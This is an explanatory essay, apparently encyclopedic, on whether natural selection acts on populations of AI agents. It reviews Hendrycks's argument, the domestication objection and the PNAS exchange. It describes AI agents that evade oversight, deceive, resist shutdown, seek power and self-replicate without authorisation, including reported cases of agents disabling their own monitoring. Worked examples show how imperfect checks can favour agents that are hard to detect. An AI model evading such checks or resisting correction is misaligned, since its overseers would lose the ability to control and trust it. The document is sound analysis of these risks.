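# Selection pressure on populations of AI agents: a property of the agents or of their environment?

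## What selection is and what agenticness measures

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. It may search the web, write and run code, or place orders. Companies run many agents, copy the versions that do well and drop the ones that do badly, so the mix of agents in use can change over time even if no single agent does. Biologists call this kind of change in plants and animals natural selection. There is a small but growing literature on what selection would do to a population of AI agents, which is a set of agents that can disappear, persist or multiply at different rates.

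The question matters for safety because people cite two different features as making AI systems risky. One is how agentic a system is, or roughly how much it can get done on its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty widely used agents, notes that researchers often cite highly agentic systems as a risk factor for loss of control. The other feature is how strongly competition selects among systems. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) argues that debates on AI safety have underrated systems whose components can undergo Darwinian evolution. In response, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing risk management. The assessment would examine both the model and the whole agentic system around it.

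An agenticness score describes a system, but selection may instead describe the population, the market in which the agents work, or the company that runs them. The two features therefore may not fit on one scorecard.

### Lewontin's conditions

Biologists mostly take their statement of when selection happens from a geneticist, Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary there is. It has three parts:

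- Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
- Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
- Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity).

While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin restated the conditions in 1985, in a passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, and called them necessary as well as sufficient. The 1985 version requires traits to be heritable, whereas the 1970 version requires fitness itself to be heritable. Traits can be heritable even when fitness is not. Lewontin pointed out that once a population has settled into a stable equilibrium under selection, parents and offspring no longer correlate in fitness.

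The conditions for selection don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat are under selection if one divides faster than the other. By the same reasoning, two coding agents that companies copy at different speeds would be under selection even if there were more than enough computing power for both.

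Fitness here means the expected number of copies or successors that an agent of a given kind leaves in a given environment, so it can change when the environment does. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA that copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When the researchers added a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant differed from the ordinary strand in both conditions, but it was fitter only when the chemical was present. Selection pressure means the conditions, such as the presence of that chemical, that make some traits lead to more copies than others, and how strongly they do so.

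### What varies, copies and disappears among AI agents

AI agents can differ in their weights (the numbers in a model that are set during training), their system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), their tools and their stored memory. Nearly all of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued use models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so much of the variety among deployed agents probably comes from what developers build around the model.

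*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI systems. A trained model is a single block that generates no variants of its own, and random changes to its weights move it away from the optimum found in training. This objection seems fair for weights but weaker for prompts, because a language model can reword a prompt in seconds and the new version will usually still work.

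A developer can copy an agent by duplicating it outright, reusing a prompt that worked, or training a new model on an older one's output. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats training on model output as inheritance and merging two models' weights as recombination, the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. It also shows why a population can change without selection. In its basic model of inheritance, each generation is a random sample of the last, so some items of knowledge become rarer or vanish by chance alone, which biologists call drift. Showing selection among AI agents therefore requires ruling out drift.

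Agents disappear when a developer retires them, a customer cancels, or funding runs out. Who or what decides this varies widely. Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control copying, from ecosystem scenarios, in which an open environment determines both. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how close the world is to a dangerous ecosystem scenario, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond to him in *Reply to Boudry*.

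Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Twenty agents, all running on the same model, answer arithmetic problems for pay and differ only in their system prompts. An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves the population. Its replacement gets a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a comparison version without money, two agents leave at random each round, and their replacements get reworded copies of the prompts of randomly chosen parents. This version keeps variation and heredity but removes differential fitness, so any change in it comes from chance or from a bias in the rewording.

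In this market, a parent passes its prompt to its offspring, while the running agent, made up of the prompt and the model, does the calculations, loses money and can go bankrupt. Philosophers of biology call what gets copied a replicator. An interactor is something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* credits the term "interactor" to David Hull. An interactor can be bigger than one agent. Lewontin noted that his principles still make sense if "population" replaces "individual", and a company that copies a whole team of agents because the team did well would be selecting among teams.

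### Selection, learning and planning

If the agents in use next year are better at staying in use than this year's, the cause could be selection among agents or learning within each agent.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes these with a simple model. Each agent picks one of two actions. In each generation only one action succeeds, and only the agents that picked it leave copies. Suppose 10 of 100 agents belong to a lineage (a line of agents linked by copying) that picks action A 80% of the time, and the other 90 pick it 40% of the time. If A succeeds, 8 agents from the lineage and 36 of the others leave copies, so the lineage grows from 10% of the population to about 18% without any agent having learned anything.

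That is selection alone, which Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution. It can only spread behaviour that some agents already have, so when the best behaviour starts out rare, adaptation can take arbitrarily long. In their Lamarckian version, agents also learn during their lives and pass on what they learned, so adaptation no longer depends on how common the best behaviour was at the start. In their agent-directed version, each agent decides how many variants of itself to produce, tests them and keeps the best. If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest in the long run and selection alone is the slowest.

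An agent that searches for improvements relies on its own evaluation of the variants, whereas selection acts on what actually happened to the agents. If the agent's evaluation has the wrong target, more search only gets it to the wrong behaviour sooner. In the model, selection can eventually correct the population's behaviour, though perhaps slowly. Real systems combine these mechanisms. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the cases Lo and Zhao discuss, agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations.

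Selection also differs from planning to survive. An agent that hides a copy of itself because a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task needs a goal, some grasp of its situation and a plan. Selection can happen without any of these. Pilgrim and colleagues never told their agents how the market paid or that bankruptcy existed, and gave them no feedback or memory, so the agents had no way to scheme. They contrast this with a bidding arena built by Ying and colleagues, where each agent adapts individually by reflecting on how it did and rewriting its own instructions. A clever plan may also have no effect on selection, for example if an agent saves itself once with a trick that no later copy inherits. When the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will favour agents that escape oversight or gather resources, he is describing selection, which does not depend on any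 agent planning to do either.

### Where agenticness comes from

The current technical sense of "agenticness" comes from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. They saw no clear line between agents and a system like GPT-4, so they treated agenticness as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the better it can reach complex goals in complex surroundings, adapting as it goes, while people supervise it only a little. They broke this into four components.

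Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a human, and how wide a range of them it can achieve. A system that answers analytical questions about law and programming has more of it than one that sorts texts into "law" and "programming". Environmental complexity is how complex an environment the system can succeed in; a program that plays any board game expertly rates higher than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected, which human customer-service staff do better than a rule-based phone menu. Independent execution is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human help. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than an ordinary car.

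Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness and self-motivation, and they generally assume that humans set the goals. They list "adoption races" among the indirect impacts of agentic systems, not among the components of agenticness.

A second scheme from the same year has a different purpose. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

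- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how
- directness of impact, the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve some quantifiable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead

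Chan and colleagues illustrate agenticness with a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text, while a more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest. Autonomy alone does not make a system very agentic. Factory robots run for long stretches without an operator, but Chan and colleagues deny that these robots have agency because they affect only the product in front of them.

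Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and settled on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is a system's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. Generality is the breadth of roles and tasks it can handle, which Shavit and colleagues had set apart from agenticness, although their goal complexity lets some of it back in. Each dimension runs from 0 to 5, and the scores together make up an "agentic profile". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel worked out four:

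| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on every other dimension of agenticness, so which of them is more agentic depends on how one weights the dimensions.

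Later work has adapted these schemes. The first edition of the agent survey, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), loosely followed the four characteristics of Chan and colleagues. A year later Staufer and colleagues replaced them with autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality, and required products to meet all four criteria to be included. To meet the criterion for goal complexity, for instance, an agent must be able to reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and work from a high-level task description. Environmental interaction requires write access to a computer and a free choice of tools.

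Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, added a threshold that a system must meet before it is placed on the scale. To count as an agent, it must measurably change its environment, pursue goals over several steps and keep track of the state of things. Agents are then placed on five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence. Temporal coherence, which is new, means that a system stays consistent in memory, context and intent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, matched the five dimensions to existing tests. In one of these, for tool use, an agent gains a point for the best use of a tool, loses a point for misuse and loses half a point for passing over a better tool.

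Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), states that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. The schemes differ, but none has an entry for selection. The closest is adaptability, or learning and adaptation in Bent's version, which describes one system adapting, not a population.

### Two distinctions from philosophy

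An intrinsic property is one that a thing has whatever its surroundings, and a relational property is one that it has only in relation to something else. A door key's shape is intrinsic because it stays the same wherever the key is. The key's ability to open the front door is relational because it also depends on the lock. If the landlord changes the lock, the key no longer opens the door, even though the key itself hasn't changed.

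The agenticness schemes already combine properties of the agent with properties of its environment. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy depends on both the kind of environment and what the agent can do in it. An agent with limited powers in the physical world scores 3 for efficacy, the same as one with intermediate powers that can affect the world only through people. They add that the profile of a single underlying model may vary hugely with where people deploy it and which tools they give it.

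Environmental complexity is harder to classify. In the OpenAI paper it is a capacity, and a program that can play any board game keeps that capacity while it is playing chess. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) adopts the four OpenAI components but describes this one as the changeable nature of the places where people deploy agents. By that description, moving an unchanged agent from a test bench to a hydrogen refuelling site could raise its score. If published dimensions can depend on where a system is, selection can't be kept off the list just because it is relational. But being relational isn't enough to include it, since an agent's distance from the nearest power station is also relational.

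The other distinction is between a group agent, which is a collective that has goals of its own and acts on them, and a mere collection of interacting agents. The usual example of a group agent is a company board, which can vote to open a branch that several members opposed and then have the company sign the lease and hire the staff. Drivers in a traffic jam are a mere collection. Each reacts to the car in front, but no driver is trying to cause the jam, and the drivers have no joint goal that it serves.

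With AI, the label "multi-agent system" does not show which of these is meant. Often it means only that software splits a task among several calls to a language model. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, liken this to breaking a long program into subroutines, and argue that the split alone adds no new motivation or goal. The arithmetic market is harder to classify. Pilgrim and colleagues speak of a "collective optimisation process" above the level of the individual agent, but their twenty agents never communicate, and nothing in the set-up gives them a common goal.

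## The argument that selection favours agents that evade oversight or gather resources

The best-known version of this argument comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, an essay for a wide audience. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens the safety measures people would otherwise use to shape their systems. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Even if some developers build agents that put human interests first, he expects other developers' agents to outcompete them.

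In the biological sense used here, an agent is "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, such as its code or its prompt, at the expense of others, even if it doesn't intend to. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no plan, but it makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. Hendrycks uses the word so broadly that it often covers an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job, so some of the behaviour he calls selfish is behaviour customers would find useful.

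### Whether the conditions for selection hold

Hendrycks expects AI development to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. He expects variation because companies, armies and private users will adapt their agents to different purposes. Heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that each version somewhat resemble the last, so even a model that developers train from scratch can qualify if they reuse earlier data and methods. Fitness will differ because people will adopt some agents more than others.

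Hendrycks's example from ordinary software is the web browser. Chrome won users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking. Internet Explorer had an advantage for a while because some websites required it and users couldn't remove it, but it fell behind, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product even though browsers don't reproduce biologically. This took a few decades. He thinks AI agents could go through generations far faster, since a program can copy and change code in minutes.

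Hendrycks bases the formal argument on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In the simplest case, where offspring have the same trait values as their parents, the change in the average equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. If the trait is how hard an agent is to shut down, the average rises when harder-to-stop agents leave more copies than the rest, because the covariance is positive, and falls when they leave fewer, because it is negative. The equation holds for any population, so it can't show which of these will happen with AI agents, and most of the disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics is about that question.

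The conditions for natural selection are less controversial. A forum post, *Darwin's LLMs*, holds that natural selection already shapes language models, whatever their developers intend. Even Hendrycks's critics agree that many forms of market competition satisfy Lewontin's minimal definition, though they object to what Hendrycks infers from it.

### Competition and safety

Competition can reduce oversight even if nobody wants less of it. In the scenario Hendrycks describes, companies that hold back from giving their AIs more freedom lose ground to those that don't. A company starts by checking its AI's work carefully, but after months or years without a correction, the checks begin to look like a waste of money and the company drops them. It also gives the AI vaguer tasks. An AI that has written good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year is told to come up with a new campaign, and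 may later get a bank account and the power to hire and fire.

Hendrycks thinks the history of AI already shows the trend. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched over 200 million moves per second using explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing. It could also learn other games, but its developers could no longer see directly why it made a move. Large language models went further and acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor noticed before release. Each time, the more capable method prevailed even though it was less transparent.

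This is decent evidence that researchers and buyers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they will give up obedience, because an agent that ignores instructions performs worse for the customer.

Competition has also made some technologies safer. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where airlines compete on their safety records and a disaster can ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although early critics predicted that competing operators would cut corners. Regulation pushed both industries towards safety, and passengers put further pressure on airlines.

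Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from aeroplanes and reactors in two ways. Reactor regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, but general-purpose AI can fail in many ways that nobody has listed. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that using AI for many purposes also tests it in many ways, and that people bred plants and animals successfully for millennia without knowing how inheritance worked, although new potato varieties were occasionally poisonous.

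Another difference, which matters more for the argument about selection, is that plane crashes are public. Passengers and regulators learn of them and can punish the airline, so the market selects for safety. But if an agent gets its results by breaking a rule and nobody finds out, the customer sees only the good results and may order more copies of the agent.

### Why weaker constraints can pay

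Hendrycks's argument that competition leads to selfishness starts from the premise that an agent with fewer constraints has more options. Suppose two companies give their agents the same job, but one tells its agent never to break the law and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can use any plan the first can, plus some that involve breaking the law undetected. Usually the extra plans don't help and the two agents do equally well, but occasionally one does help, and then the second agent does better. If companies copy whichever agent does best, the less constrained kind will spread.

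Even a small advantage can matter. In a made-up example, if loosely constrained agents start as 1% of a population and leave 2% more copies per generation than strict ones, they make up about 7% of the population after 100 generations and about 35% after 200. A check that removes 5% of them each generation would lower their growth relative to the strict agents from 1.02 to about 0.97, and they would die out. Removing just under 2% per generation would be enough to hold their share steady.

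But more options help an agent only if it chooses well among them. An agent that underestimates the risk of getting caught would do better with fewer. Strictness can also get an agent more work, since a bank might refuse to hire any agent that doesn't reliably keep to the rules. One of Hendrycks's own loose constraints allows the agent to risk getting caught only if the fines do not exceed the profits, so even in his example, large enough fines would remove the loose agent's advantage.

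He lists other traits that could help an agent spread, including being useful, merely seeming useful, self-preservation and power-seeking. Seeming useful could help because users who know less than the agent may reward it for telling them what they expect to hear.

Evolution has also produced plenty of cooperation, as in ants and vampire bats, but Hendrycks doubts that it would do the same between AI and people. Returning favours benefits an agent only while the other side has something to offer. Helping relatives would lead AI agents to favour one another, since they resemble each other far more than they resemble humans. Competition between groups rewards those that work well together, but a group of only AI agents would beat a mixed one once the humans in it stopped contributing. Hendrycks also doesn't want to rely on wiser agents being more moral, because an agent that knew what was right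 might still not do it.

These arguments are mostly about AI that no longer needs people. Today's agents depend on human customers for tasks and on human companies for computers, so by Hendrycks's reasoning they should still benefit from treating humans well.

### What imperfect checks leave behind

Hendrycks's argument about options explains why evasive agents might do well if nobody stops them. *Evolvable AI*, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in PNAS in April 2026, adds an argument about attempts to stop them. Any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help to escape it, unless the control is perfect, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The comparison is with antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant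 ones to multiply.

A check that removes rule-breaking agents can raise the share of hard-to-detect agents among the rule-breakers that remain, even if no agent tries to hide or changes its behaviour. Suppose 100 agents break a rule, 90 in a way that the check catches nine times out of ten and 10 in a way that it catches only once in ten times. After one round of checking, about nine of each kind are left. After a second round, there is about one of the easily caught kind and about eight of the other. The check has removed more than nine tenths of the rule-breakers, but the hard-to-detect kind has risen from 10% to 90% of those left.

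This would only happen if copies inherit the difference, which they won't if an agent broke the rule because of one odd request.

The comparison with antibiotics is also incomplete, because an antibiotic kills every bacterium that isn't resistant and leaves the food to the survivors, whereas a safety check leaves the 900 well-behaved agents in place. If the developer fills the empty places with copies of randomly chosen survivors, nearly all the new agents will be well behaved too, and rule-breaking will stay rare. Hidden rule-breakers become common only if they also leave more copies than honest agents, for instance because breaking the rule saves time. The comparison fits much better when people are trying to wipe out a whole population, as they would if agents were copying themselves across the internet without permission, because the only agents left to fill the space would be those the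 eradication missed.

An agent can also survive without evading any check. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so bound up with daily operations that switching it off would be very inconvenient. People will switch off the easy one more often. This requires no deception, and the operators may fully understand what they are doing. It seems the most ordinary way selection could work against control, since people already put off replacing old computer systems for similar reasons.

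### When resources turn into copies

An agent that obtains computing power or money can spread if one of its traits helps it obtain more of that resource, the resource is used to run more copies of the agent, and the copies inherit the trait. Growth then compounds, because more copies bring in more resources.

In the arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, the rules linked money to survival, but in a company that link depends on people's decisions. If one sales agent brings in twice as much revenue as another, the company keeps the money, and a manager decides whether to spend it on running more copies of that agent. Selection then favours the ability to earn money for the company. Hendrycks thinks a tendency to seek power would spread with it, because an agent with more influence and resources is better at accomplishing its creator's goals and could use its influence to keep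 its users or win new ones. Biologists call two traits correlated when selection on one also changes the other. Whether earning ability and power-seeking are correlated is an open question, since a sales agent might also earn more simply by writing better emails.

Once agents can pay for their own copying, they no longer need a manager to approve it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that because AI systems and people draw on the same resources, an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert something that humans need to survive. The system would need neither malice nor superior intelligence to do this, just as the rabies virus has neither but still manipulates the mammals it infects.

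Ramsey and Tao, in a 2026 article in Philosophy of Science, deny that selfishness is the source of the danger. The use of shared resources gives some reason to separate selfishness from danger, since a system that companies copied purely because it served them well could still use a great deal of electricity. Selfishness can also be harmless. Boudry and Friederich observe that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as cleverly using floppy ears to manipulate breeders into copying them. The description isn't strictly wrong, but it adds nothing to the fact that people like floppy ears.

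### The domestication objection

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AI meets the conditions for natural selection, he uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild. But when he says that natural selection produces selfish creatures, he relies on what happens under blind selection, where nobody chooses. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks defends ignoring the difference on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

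Boudry and Friederich use dogs as evidence. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and they often kill dogs that attack humans, or at least keep them from breeding. This process involves variation, heredity and differential reproduction, yet it produces roughly the opposite of selfishness. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats fall in between, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are firmly domesticated by this standard, because humans decide which ones to develop, approve and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild.

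Domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, because their safety depends on what their breeders want. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for being lethal while keeping full control over their reproduction.

The two philosophers also argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They take this idea from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, which arranges evolving populations along several dimensions. Lewontin's conditions set a minimum, and a population can meet them while being far from the standard cases in nature:

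| Dimension | Standard cases in nature | AI development, according to Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Unclear; designers may introduce changes on purpose |
| Size of the steps | Mostly small | Often large, including redesign from scratch |
| Inheritance | From a few parents, so that lineages branch like a tree | Companies borrow from one another, so that lineages tangle |
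| Direction | None; nobody looks ahead | Intelligent agents choose with some foresight |

Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens as lineages mix. That may be true of selection in the strict sense, but it is not very reassuring, because a less Darwinian process can be faster, as it was in Lo and Zhao's model when learning worked well. Bacteria often become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes from distant lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains how AI could do something similar by predicting which functions it needs to survive and copying in code that provides them. Only the last row of the table gives a reason to expect tame agents, and Boudry and Friederich themselves call direction the most important dimension.

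Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would pretend to be docile if it understood its situation well enough to work out how humans were selecting. But that agent would already be selfish, so the pretence can't explain how selfishness arose. A Darwinian explanation would need many generations, each a little more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing and selecting against it. This objection works against accounts that begin with a scheming agent, but less well against the arithmetic of imperfect checks, which assumes only that agents differ in how easily a check catches them.

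### Whether breeders stay in control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction between breeder scenarios, which humans control, and ecosystem scenarios, which humans don't. They argue that cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear in ecosystem scenarios, even in very simple systems. One example is Tierra, a sealed digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites. Rana and Singh like the distinction but think regulators can't use it without measurable thresholds.

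According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), both sides also agree that the AI risk debate focuses too much on the moment when machines reach human-level intelligence. They disagree about whether a breeder scenario will remain a breeder scenario. Boudry answered the April paper at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and then sent a condensed version to PNAS, which published it in July 2026 with a reply from the paper's three authors.

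One point at issue is how many people do the selecting. Boudry quotes the April paper as objecting that he and Friederich presume central control over copying. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it cheaply and pass it on, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. The three authors think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, often without thinking about it, and the breeds diverged because people wanted different things. By the same logic, having many selectors should make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type.

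Which traits spread depends on what the selectors have in common. Dog owners disagreed about size and coat, but nearly all preferred a dog that didn't bite them, so tameness spread through most breeds. If users of AI agents agree only that they want the job finished quickly, speed will spread, along with any corner-cutting that comes with it.

The three authors also point out that selection happens at several stages. A company may select for docility, and then a platform may select the same systems for how well they hold people's attention, or a criminal may select them for attacking computers. Boudry accepts this, but says that humans are still breeding such systems for human purposes, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but that distinction mainly matters for deciding who is to blame. The answer to whether agents that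 slip past filters will become more common is the same whether or not a criminal wanted them to.

### Selecting for intelligence

The most serious reply to the domestication objection is that AI developers are selecting for a trait that makes AI harder to control. Farmers selected cattle for milk and maize for plant size, and neither trait made the animal or the crop harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans can keep control because they have more of it than anything else does. According to the April paper, developers are therefore closing the gap they rely on. Controllability would fall as cognitive ability rose, even if every developer wanted to preserve it.

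Boudry answers this argument with the example of chess computers. People have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now play far better than the best grandmasters but are no harder to control than before. He thinks that a wish to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, and that either someone has to program it or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

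Chess programs do show that a system can be skilled without wanting power. But a chess program can only move pieces, so it couldn't threaten human control, no matter what it wanted. The agents at issue can write code and use other people's computers. The April paper's argument also doesn't require them to want anything. It requires that more capable agents be better at getting past a check when they do something the check is meant to stop, which is plausible.

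In their July reply, Müller and colleagues add that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, because nobody can fully inspect what goes on inside, and that this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. For example, if an agent fails badly once in 10,000 runs, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has only about a one in ten chance of seeing the failure. Over ten million runs by customers, the agent would fail this way about a thousand times. They think the trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this problem worse.

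Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, written after the reply appeared, grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders also judged by outward behaviour for millennia, without knowing any genetics, and got tame dogs. The comparison leaves out the scale of copying. A developer who overlooks a flaw may release it in a million copies at once, while a breeder who overlooks a bad temper has one bad dog, because each puppy is a new animal.

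### Deception and drives

The two sides also disagree about whether today's language models deceive anyone. The April paper says that current models are already competent at deception, and that this undermines the selectors by making it harder to tell which systems are safe. Boudry argues that deception in biology always serves an interest. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know what it is doing, but the genes behind the pattern become more common when the trick works. He argues that a language model has no such interest, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools a user. In his view, a model that seems to deceive is continuing a story as human writers would have.

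Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion from theoretical biology. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and natural selection has given it internal stand-ins for selection that help it avoid fatal mistakes. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness is a sign of poison. Language models produce outputs for people and get their goals from prompts, so on Heylighen's account they lack any drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

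If that is right, it describes systems that blind selection hasn't shaped yet. But Heylighen's own theory suggests that such selection might give them drives over enough generations, since he thinks animals got theirs that way. Boudry and Friederich say they would expect agents that strive for dominance and resist being switched off if AI systems competed for survival and resources for many generations in a truly Darwinian way.

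In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it evolved or came out of training, gives an AI system leverage over people. The system might use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation, which would allow a shift from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers.

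### If agents went feral

Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will one day reproduce without human supervision, through an accident or deliberate release. He accepts the comparison with antibiotics in that case, because every attempt to eradicate such systems would select for the ones that are hardest to find.

He doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses are the closest thing to feral AI, and some of them alter their own code to escape detection, yet defenders have kept up with them for decades. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Humans did exterminate several large animals, but those animals could not match human intelligence, whereas feral AI would face tame AI working for the defence. His argument therefore depends on the defending systems staying tame while people select them for ever greater capability, and the April paper expresses the most doubt about this point.

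Boudry and Friederich also consider AI systems that escape human control and design their own successors. They argue that this wouldn't be blind selection either, because the systems would choose with foresight, probably more than humans have ever had over their own evolution. This limits how much of AI risk one can attribute to natural selection, but it doesn't make the outcome safe for humans, and they don't say that it does.

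Neither side can show how near any of this is, so the exchange ended in an argument about caution. In the April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, while AI has been domesticated from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was about regulation, because the routes by which new diseases reach humans were known before the pandemic and stricter rules could have constrained them. Since the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry thinks this reasoning overlooks the harm of forgoing a technology, and he gives the example of countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots when COVID itself caused far more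 of them. Neither argument bears on how likely selection is to favour evasive agents. Both sides support the most concrete measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### Misbehaviour and copying

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to the ABC News report "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring". Together with the self-replication experiments, these cases are good evidence that some agents can and sometimes do act against oversight. They are not evidence of selection, which would require such agents to pass the tendency on and to leave more copies because of it. The three authors say that the self-copying in the experiments is not yet a consequence of evolution.

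Boudry believes deception currently makes a model less likely to be copied, because developers who find a model behaving deceptively retrain it and select against the behaviour in the next release. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests.

However, developers can only retrain models to remove misbehaviour they find, and the tests only measure what testers know to look for. Rising scores could mean that models are becoming better behaved, or that the obvious misbehaviour has gone and the rest has become harder to detect. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need a population in which they know each agent's traits and can count its copies.

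## What experiments with populations of AI agents have found

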